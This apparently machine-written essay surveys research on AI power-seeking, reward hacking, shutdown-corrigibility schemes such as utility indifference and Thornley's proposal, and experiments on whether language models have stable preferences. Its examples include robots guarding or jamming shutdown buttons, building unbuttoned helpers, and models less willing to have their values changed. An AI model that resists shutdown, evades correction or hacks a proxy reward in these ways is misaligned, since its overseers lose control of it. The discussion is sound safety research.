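This is consistent with the theorem about shutdown because the two models describe shutdown differently. If shutdown is a single final state, the agent gives up every other outcome by entering it. But an agent can also care about what happens after it shuts down. Suppose the parcel robot can put its last parcel in any of three places before switching itself off in the dead end. That branch now has three final outcomes, as many as the hub, and if all six have independent random values, each branch is equally likely to contain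 the best one. Whether random values favour survival therefore depends on how many outcomes the agent can bring about without surviving.

A preprint, *The Veto Variable* (2026), accepts that Gallow's analysis finds no general bias towards survival, but argues that an agent can prefer not to be shut down without one. If a goal requires the agent to keep running for some time, stopping it early makes the goal less likely to be achieved. This applies to a robot that has to deliver parcels all day, but not to an agent whose goal someone else could achieve equally well, or to one with no goal. The argument therefore replaces the assumption of random desires with one about which goals AI systems will have, which seems reasonable for systems that people build to do long tasks.

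Another of Gallow's biases is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper that Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote and *Philosophical Studies* accepted, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### When options can't be ranked

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original idea in a more general setting. Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree and has a random utility function over the final outcomes. The function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and doesn't rule out any range of utility functions.

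These two conditions still allow constant functions to be highly probable, so Tarsney adds a third assumption that deals with them separately. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the four rooms are all equally good, and otherwise their values are independent and random. The hub is then strictly better with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. So the robot probably doesn't strictly prefer the hub, even though no outcome has an advantage over any other.

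Tarsney concludes that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more of it. For example, suppose a robot has two options in a building with ten rooms. The first lets it choose freely between two of the rooms. The second gives it a 1/2 chance to choose any of the ten, and otherwise sends it to a room picked at random.

If exactly one room is good, the gamble gets the robot there with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The first option succeeds only if the good room is one of its two, so the gamble is better in 8 cases out of 10. If exactly one room is bad, the first option always succeeds, because at least one of its two rooms is good. The gamble succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the first option is better in every case. We therefore can't predict which option the robot will prefer without knowing whether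 it considers few or most of the rooms good.

The problem disappears if one option is absolute power, because a free choice among all ten rooms is at least as good as any other option, whatever the rooms are worth. Tarsney therefore thinks that the appeal of power is a better guide to the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly complete control. Even then, an agent with constant values has no reason to take that chance, and one that is easy to please may have very little.

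Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that predictions of catastrophe need a much stronger claim than any of these results provide: that many agents will seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that power would help many agents, or even that many will seek some of it, isn't enough. Thorstad, for example, wants to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

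Thorstad describes two kinds of values that could lead an agent to disempower humanity. The agent might treat human disempowerment as far less bad than it is, or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm to people. The universe of bits contains both kinds. An agent that gives the human bits no weight burns them, and so does one that gives them 0.3 points each, because it can gain more elsewhere. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably have somewhat wrong goals. But an AI that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea is misaligned, and it is hard to see why it would take over the world.

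### Reward functions that are almost right

Designers try to write reward functions that capture what they want, rather than drawing them at random, but they usually get them slightly wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise such a proxy. They call the proxy and the true reward function hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

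A constant reward function is unhackable with every other reward function because it never ranks one policy above another, so no change of policy can increase it while lowering the other reward. But a cleaning robot with a constant reward has no reason to clean.

Suppose a robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the reward function counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse, so the reward function and the owner's values form a hackable pair. If the reward function counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, provided the robot either certainly cleans each room or certainly doesn't.

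This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. One policy cleans only the attic, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, for a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The first policy gets the higher proxy reward, even though the owner prefers the second.

The main theorem covers every finite Markov decision process in which all randomised policies are available. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or at least one of them is constant. The proof is easiest to follow for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. An unhackable pair of non-constant functions must share a best policy and a worst one. Suppose some other policy lies 30% of the way from worst to best by the true reward and 70% of the way by the proxy. Tossing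 a fair coin to choose between the best and worst policies lies 50% of the way by both. The coin toss therefore ranks above the other policy under the true reward but below it under the proxy, so the pair is hackable. An unhackable pair must place every policy equally far along the scale, and so must rank all policies in the same order.

A constant reward function is exempt because its best and worst policies are equally good, so "30% of the way" between them has no meaning. The same division of zero by zero made it impossible to calculate beliefs from a constant utility function. A nearly constant reward function is not exempt, since a reward of 0.001 for cleaning the attic ranks policies exactly as a reward of 1 does and is hackable in the same cases.

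The theorem also holds for policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, so considering only those doesn't help. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies does. If those policies don't all behave alike, then for every reward function there is a non-constant one that ranks them differently but is unhackable with it.

Hackable pairs aren't always dangerous in practice. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite order, but training may never come near those policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition may be too strict and suggest measuring how likely or how large such a reversal is. The theorem shows that a non-constant proxy can be completely safe only if it ranks all policies correctly or something restricts the available policies. It doesn't show how much harm an imperfect proxy will do.

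### Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

Designers could also deliberately make an agent's values trivial in one respect, so that it has strong preferences about its work but doesn't mind whether people switch it off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky examine one method, utility indifference. The agent has a normal utility function that applies if nobody presses its shutdown button, and a second one that rewards it for shutting down if somebody does. If somebody presses the button, the agent also receives a bonus that exactly makes up for the difference in expected utility between the two cases.

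Suppose the parcel robot expects to deliver ten parcels, worth 1 point each, if nobody presses the button, and gets 1 point for switching itself off if somebody does. Without a bonus, a press would lower its expected score from 10 points to 1, so it would have a reason to guard the button. With a 9-point bonus when the button is pressed, it expects 10 points either way.

The designers calculate the bonus separately for each plan. If a plan is worth X when nobody presses the button, the bonus makes it worth X when somebody does. If *p* is the probability of a press, the plan's expected utility is

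*p* × X + (1 − *p*) × X = X

The robot's expected score doesn't depend on the probability that somebody presses the button, so the robot gains nothing by changing that probability. If disabling the button would take as long as delivering one parcel, the robot leaves the button alone, because disabling it would lower the score from 10 points to 9. Once somebody has pressed the button, the bonus no longer depends on what the robot does, so the robot shuts down to get the remaining point.

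The same calculation causes the method's main problems. If the button breaks and repairing it would take as long as delivering one parcel, the robot won't repair it. The robot also ignores the chance of a shutdown when it plans. It might stack parcels across a fire exit because it plans to move them by evening, even if it is 99% sure that somebody will switch it off at noon.

The robot might also build a helper. If a helper without a shutdown button would deliver one more parcel than a helper with one, the robot will leave the button out. The helper may then keep working after someone presses the robot's button, which scores lower on the robot's second utility function, but the bonus grows to make up for that too.

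People could address the first problem by maintaining the button themselves, but this is harder for the buttons of helpers that the robot builds without telling anyone. The designers could reward the robot for keeping all the buttons working, but they would then have to specify exactly what that means, and the robot would no longer be neutral about buttons.

### No preference about when shutdown happens

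Thornley has proposed a different kind of neutrality, based on the preferential gaps he used to argue against coherence theorems. Ordinary indifference wouldn't be enough, because any small improvement to one option would make the agent prefer it. If a robot were indifferent between delivering five parcels on a short day and ten on a long one, an extra parcel on the long day could lead it to resist being switched off early, and an extra parcel on the short day could lead it to seek shutdown. Utility indifference avoids this by recalculating the bonus every time.

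Thornley would instead train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until it shuts down. The robot would prefer ten parcels to nine on a long day, and five to four on a short day, but would have no preference between a long day and a short one, whatever the number of parcels on each. He defines a lack of preference as choosing at random between the two options.

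With some further conditions, he proves that such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the probability of each length. Suppose the robot has an equal chance of a short day and a long one. Jamming the button would cut the chance of a short day to 10%, but it would also mean one fewer parcel on either kind of day.

| | Short day | Long day | Ordinary expected value | Value if both lengths always count equally |
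|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 parcels | 10 parcels | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Jam the button | 4 parcels | 9 parcels | 8.5 | 6.5 |

An ordinary maximiser of expected deliveries jams the button, but Thornley's agent doesn't, because jamming makes it one parcel worse off whichever kind of day it has. The same would be true if it wanted paperclips instead of deliveries. The main attraction of the proposal is that it might keep an agent from resisting shutdown even if its designers had given it the wrong goal.

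A robot that chooses at random between days of different lengths would sometimes resist shutdown if resisting guaranteed a long day and not resisting guaranteed a short one. In practice, it can rarely be certain of either. If both actions leave some chance of each length, the robot can compare them length by length, as in the table, and it reliably leaves the shutdown button alone.

Another worry is that the threat of money pumps might lead the agent to complete its preferences. Thornley again replies that the agent can avoid exploitation, in this case by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices affect present ones, but he answers that a designer only needs to know that an agent can do this, which it clearly can.

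Training is also difficult, because in a Markov decision process at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state, so ordinary training may produce an agent that never chooses at random. Thornley proposes giving the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and preventing it from observing or remembering its earlier choices, so that it has to randomise to do well. He and his co-authors found that this worked in simple reinforcement learning agents. He also expects the pattern to be easier to instil than an aversion to resisting shutdown, which depends on complicated human judgements, such as that avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resisting but avoiding it by doing good work doesn't.

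The protection works only if resisting shutdown would set back the agent's other goals. If unplugging the button's cable would clear a shortcut and save the robot a minute on any kind of day, the robot would unplug it. The agent also has no reason to protect itself from accidents that would end its trajectory. If a collision with a van counts as a shutdown, the robot won't wait at the kerb to avoid being hit, unless the collision would also reduce its deliveries compared with other days of the same length.

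## Do the choices of language models show nonconstant values?

The choices of language models mostly do show nonconstant values, in a weak sense. The models usually don't choose like an indifferent agent that breaks ties by tossing a coin or taking whichever option comes first. Strictly speaking, no choices can rule out constant values, because a constant function makes every choice optimal. Each test therefore needs an assumption about how a model with no preferences would behave.

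### What a model with no preferences would do

In the simplest test, a researcher describes two options, A and B, and asks the model which it prefers. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, so the researcher can sometimes read off the probabilities of "A" and "B". In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) note that an indifferent model with no bias towards the first option should give each label a probability of one half.

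Many models have a position bias, so researchers often ask each question with the options in both orders and average the answers. If a model always answers "A", it picks each option once and the average is 50:50, the same as for a coin toss.

An indifferent model could also break ties by some feature of the text, for example by picking whichever description comes first alphabetically. Swapping the order in which the options are presented wouldn't change these choices, so the model would seem to have strong preferences.

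Researchers also look for cycles in choices among three options. Choosing one option from each of the three pairs can turn out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

| Test | Tosses a coin | Always takes the first option | Follows some other fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, averaged over both orders | About 50:50 | Exactly 50:50 | Can look like a strong preference |
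| Cycles among three options | 25% | 25% if the order is random | None if the rule ranks the options |
| Dividing a budget at changing prices | Almost always inconsistent | Consistent if it spends everything on the first good | Can be perfectly consistent |

### Choosing between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to compare 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to pick the pairs likely to be most informative. They presented the options in both orders and, in most experiments, repeated each question ten times.

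They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. If μ is the average and σ² the variance,

probability of choosing X over Y = Φ((μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ²(X) + σ²(Y)))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If X has an average utility of 1, Y has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose X about 84% of the time. If every outcome has the same average, the formula gives 50% for every pair.

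Larger models' choices were further from 50:50, and the fitted utilities predicted them better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed cycles. These results rule out the possibility that the models were tossing a coin or always taking the first option, but not that they were choosing alphabetically, which never produces a cycle. To see whether wording mattered, the researchers translated the questions into six other languages for two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The rankings stayed much the same, which would be surprising if the models had been choosing alphabetically.

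Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a model's utility for a lottery equals the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. The match was closer for models that scored higher on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the candidates in a future election. But a model with constant utilities, like the indifferent parcel robot, would match perfectly, so the test is informative only because the models' other choices have already made constant values implausible.

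Another experiment used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. Larger models tended to rank a starting state higher if it was more likely to lead to a good final state. The fit became much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. Constant utilities would have fit equally well with any probabilities, so the models' utilities were not constant, and they reflected realistic probabilities. This is stronger evidence than a consistent ranking, because it suggests that the models rank some outcomes highly for what they lead to.

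The fitted utilities also predicted answers to questions without a list of options, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. In the largest models, more than 60% of answers named the option with the highest fitted utility.

Nonconstant utilities needn't favour seizing power. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. Most models somewhat favoured outcomes that gave the AI non-coercive power, and this preference showed no trend with model size. Larger models were more opposed to coercive power. They were also less willing to have their values changed, though the researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

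### What always answering "A" means

When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models use position to express indifference when they have to pick an answer. They found that the fitted utilities predict choices better if answering "A" in both orders is counted as a 50:50 preference.

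The example shows that GPT-4o's answers depend on the amount of money, which they shouldn't if all these outcomes had the same value. But it doesn't show that the model is indifferent between $3,000 and the car. The model might be unable to compare them, as with the egg and the wedding album. Thornley's test would add a dollar to the $3,000. An indifferent agent that values money would then take the cash in both orders, while an agent with a preferential gap might still answer "A" each time. Adding $7,000 can't distinguish the two agents, because it may be enough to make both prefer the cash.

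The better predictions don't settle this either. If a model had a weak preference for the car and a stronger habit of answering "A", it would also answer "A" in both orders, and averaging would remove the effect of the habit. A 50:50 result can therefore come from indifference, a gap, or a preference too weak to overcome the model's position bias.

### Making one option better

A fitted utility function may only summarise answers the model has already given. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, cite an argument by philosophers that such representations are easy to construct, and say the real test is whether a model's values extend to new cases.

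They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used a language model to write seven versions of each, from worst to best. Their instructions give the example of a generator whose quality ranges from poor to excellent. After checking the results, they kept 100 of these sets. They then had models choose between each version in a set and the same 30 statements, 20 times per statement and in both orders. If a model prefers a mediocre generator to some other outcome, it should also prefer an excellent one to that outcome, so the generator's win rate against a given statement shouldn't fall as its quality improves.

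Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of these seven-step series never fell, with a range from 10.1% for a model without chat training to 80.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 when it reasoned before answering. When models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, but they often contradicted the ladder's order when comparing each version with something else.

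Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues found. GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, and it raised the smallest model's score from 25.3% to 58.2%.

The measure is strict, since a series fails if the model picks one version 10 times out of 20 and the next version 9 times. A model with constant values could get almost any score:

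- If it always answers "A", every version wins exactly 10 times out of 20. The win rate never falls, so the model scores 100%.
- If it tosses a coin each time, only about 0.2% of its series never fall, so it scores close to zero.

We therefore can't infer nonconstant values from a high consistency score or constant values from a low one. Opus 4.6 had the highest consistency score but also the flattest win rates. The flat win rates could be due to indifference or to strong preferences. For example, someone who would always rather save a life than own a generator gives the generator a win rate of zero, however good it is.

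Ajayi and colleagues' other results are better evidence against constant values. An indifferent model that tossed coins or went by position would pick the better version half the time, not 97.3% of the time. The researchers also used each version's place on the ladder to predict choices they had held back. On average, there was a 91.8% chance that a case in which the version won got a higher predicted probability than one in which it lost, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the places on the ladder.

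So the models' choices depend on how good an outcome is, but often no single fixed ranking describes them exactly. Some of the inconsistency may come from the ladders. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that models may not be able to tell some neighbouring versions apart.

### Testing the axioms directly

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

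- Completeness: they asked each question twice with the options swapped, for example $100 today or $105 tomorrow. The model had to give the same answer both times.
- Transitivity: they asked about all three pairs from a set of three options and looked for cycles.
- Continuity: they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points. The model should switch from one option to the other only once.
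- Independence: they checked whether mixing the same third gamble into both options reversed the model's choice.

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that didn't. But a model that always answered "Indifferent" would never produce a cycle or reverse a preference, and it would give the same answer when the options were swapped.

In the tests of continuity and independence, the question also included an instruction to maximise the model's monetary gain. Passing these tests shows that the model can pursue an assigned goal, which may have little to do with any preferences of its own.

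The available answers can greatly affect the results. In one transcript, a model chose between receiving $20 and receiving $30. Its written reasoning alternated between taking the larger amount and pointing out that an AI can't receive money, and it answered "Indifferent". In a separate experiment, Qwen3-4B had to choose between a gamble and a sure amount, with no instruction to maximise money. With reasoning on, it nearly always took the option with the higher average payoff. The "Indifferent" answer suggests that money has no value to the model, while Qwen3-4B's choices suggest that it values every dollar equally. Both results could come from a model trying to work out what kind of answer was expected.

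Another experiment shows why the no-preference baseline matters. Models chose between an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls and an urn with an unknown mixture, and won money if a red ball was drawn. Most models strongly preferred the known urn. One version of Olmo3-7B seemed indifferent between the urns, which would be sensible if it had no reason to expect more or fewer red balls in the unknown one. But Tak and colleagues found that its choices mostly followed the order of the options.

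Tak and colleagues also asked Qwen3-4B for the lowest price at which it would sell household objects such as a mug, and the highest price it would pay for them. On average it would sell for $5.17 and buy for $7.89. If it acted on these answers, someone could repeatedly buy an object from it and sell it back for a profit of $2.72 each time. As with the professor and the dean, whether this is a mistake depends on whether the model values money. They suggest that the model may be giving a "fair price" instead of its own valuation.

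### Spending a budget

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an older experiment in which GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at different prices. The task had four versions, in which the goods were risky assets, payments at two dates, payments to two people, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times and checked the purchases with GARP and the efficiency index.

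The average index was between 0.997 and 0.999 in the four versions, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people who did the same tasks. Almost all (99.9%) of the simulated buyers who divided their points at random violated GARP. So GPT-3.5 wasn't choosing at random, but it could have been following a fixed rule, like the program that spends half its budget on each fruit.

The estimated utility functions suggest what such a rule might be. Chen and colleagues fitted two parameters, one for the weight on one of the two goods and one for how readily the model substituted between them. In all four versions, the weight was between 0.50 and 0.51 and the substitution parameter was between 0.47 and 0.52.

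If both parameters were exactly 0.5, the model would divide its points in proportion to how much of each good a point buys. For example, if a point bought two units of meat or one unit of tomatoes, the model would spend two thirds of its points on meat and one third on tomatoes. This rule always maximises √meat + √tomatoes, so it passes GARP at any prices. A program could follow it without reading what the goods are. Chen and colleagues didn't test for such a rule, but it would explain why the estimates were nearly the same for assets and tomatoes.

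The model's consistency also depended on the wording. When the researchers stated how many points a unit costs instead of how many units a point buys, the average index fell to between 0.698 and 0.901. When the model had to choose from 11 bundles, the average was between 0.780 and 0.908. Chen and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar wording may lead the model to use phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split". This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always split its points equally would satisfy GARP.

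*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results of this kind vary with the prompt, the model and the subject. It recommends using them to diagnose how a trained system behaves, not as evidence that the system has a stable utility function. Andrews, who proposes using such tests in training, points out that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and fairly few budgets.

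### Choosing a task and then doing it

In most of these experiments, the model's answer had no consequences for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The researchers estimated each model's position bias separately from its task preferences, so a model that always picked the first task would show no preference between tasks.

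In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. At the same length of output, the models usually picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and the difference tended to be larger in more capable models. A model with no preferences might pick the shorter version half the time, or always pick it if it followed a rule of producing less text, but neither habit would produce a difference between tedious and creative tasks.

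In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. A model would typically choose a question from its favourite category over one from its least favourite about 97% of the time. Models tended to choose questions that involved explaining concepts and to avoid those that involved recommending products or making ethical judgements. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimated that models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time.

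Nearly every model's favourite category was "leisure", which consisted of questions designed to elicit the kind of text models write when told to write whatever they like. This agreement between the questions models choose and the text they write freely is further evidence against constant values. But a language model helped to create the leisure questions, while people wrote the others. Since the models also preferred well-written questions, they may have favoured the leisure questions partly for their style.

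More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. In comparisons of professional tasks, however, the trend toward fewer cycles mostly disappeared when the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias. Wang and colleagues argue that this exclusion isn't needed, because a model with cyclical choices is incoherent whatever the cause. This goes too far, because a model that is indifferent between three tasks and always takes the first one offered will sometimes choose in a cycle even though its preferences are transitive.

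The experiments provide good evidence that models have stable tendencies to choose some tasks over others. But these are preferences about what the model does, like those of Shah's twitching robot. The toy coherence theorem doesn't apply to them because it assumes that only the final state has value. A model that would rather explain a concept than recommend a vacuum cleaner may not care at all about what happens after the conversation.

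### Whether stated preferences predict actions

A model's stated preferences may also be a poor guide to what it does. Wang and colleagues describe several studies that found a gap between the two. Shen, Clark and Mitra reported in 2025 that models' actions often don't match the values they state. Huang and colleagues found in 2026 that different models state nearly identical values but often don't act on them. Zhou and Ackerman, also in 2026, tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. An agent that wanted the preferred outcomes and believed its work would bring them about should have tried harder.

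Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared the weights that models reported giving to different medical errors with the weights their decisions implied. A model could predict a clinical outcome or defer the decision. The reported weights often differed more from one error to another than the implied weights did, most clearly between missed cases and false alarms.

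Some models deferred almost every time. If such a model minimises expected loss, it must assign a much larger loss to an error than to deferring. But a model that valued every outcome equally and habitually deferred would make the same decisions, so these decisions alone don't rule out constant values.

The models deferred less when the researchers included a probability in the question, even when it was one the model had given earlier. If a model had already been using that estimate and fixed values for the outcomes, repeating the estimate shouldn't have changed its decision. Its choices may still depend on the outcomes, but a single set of values doesn't explain those choices.
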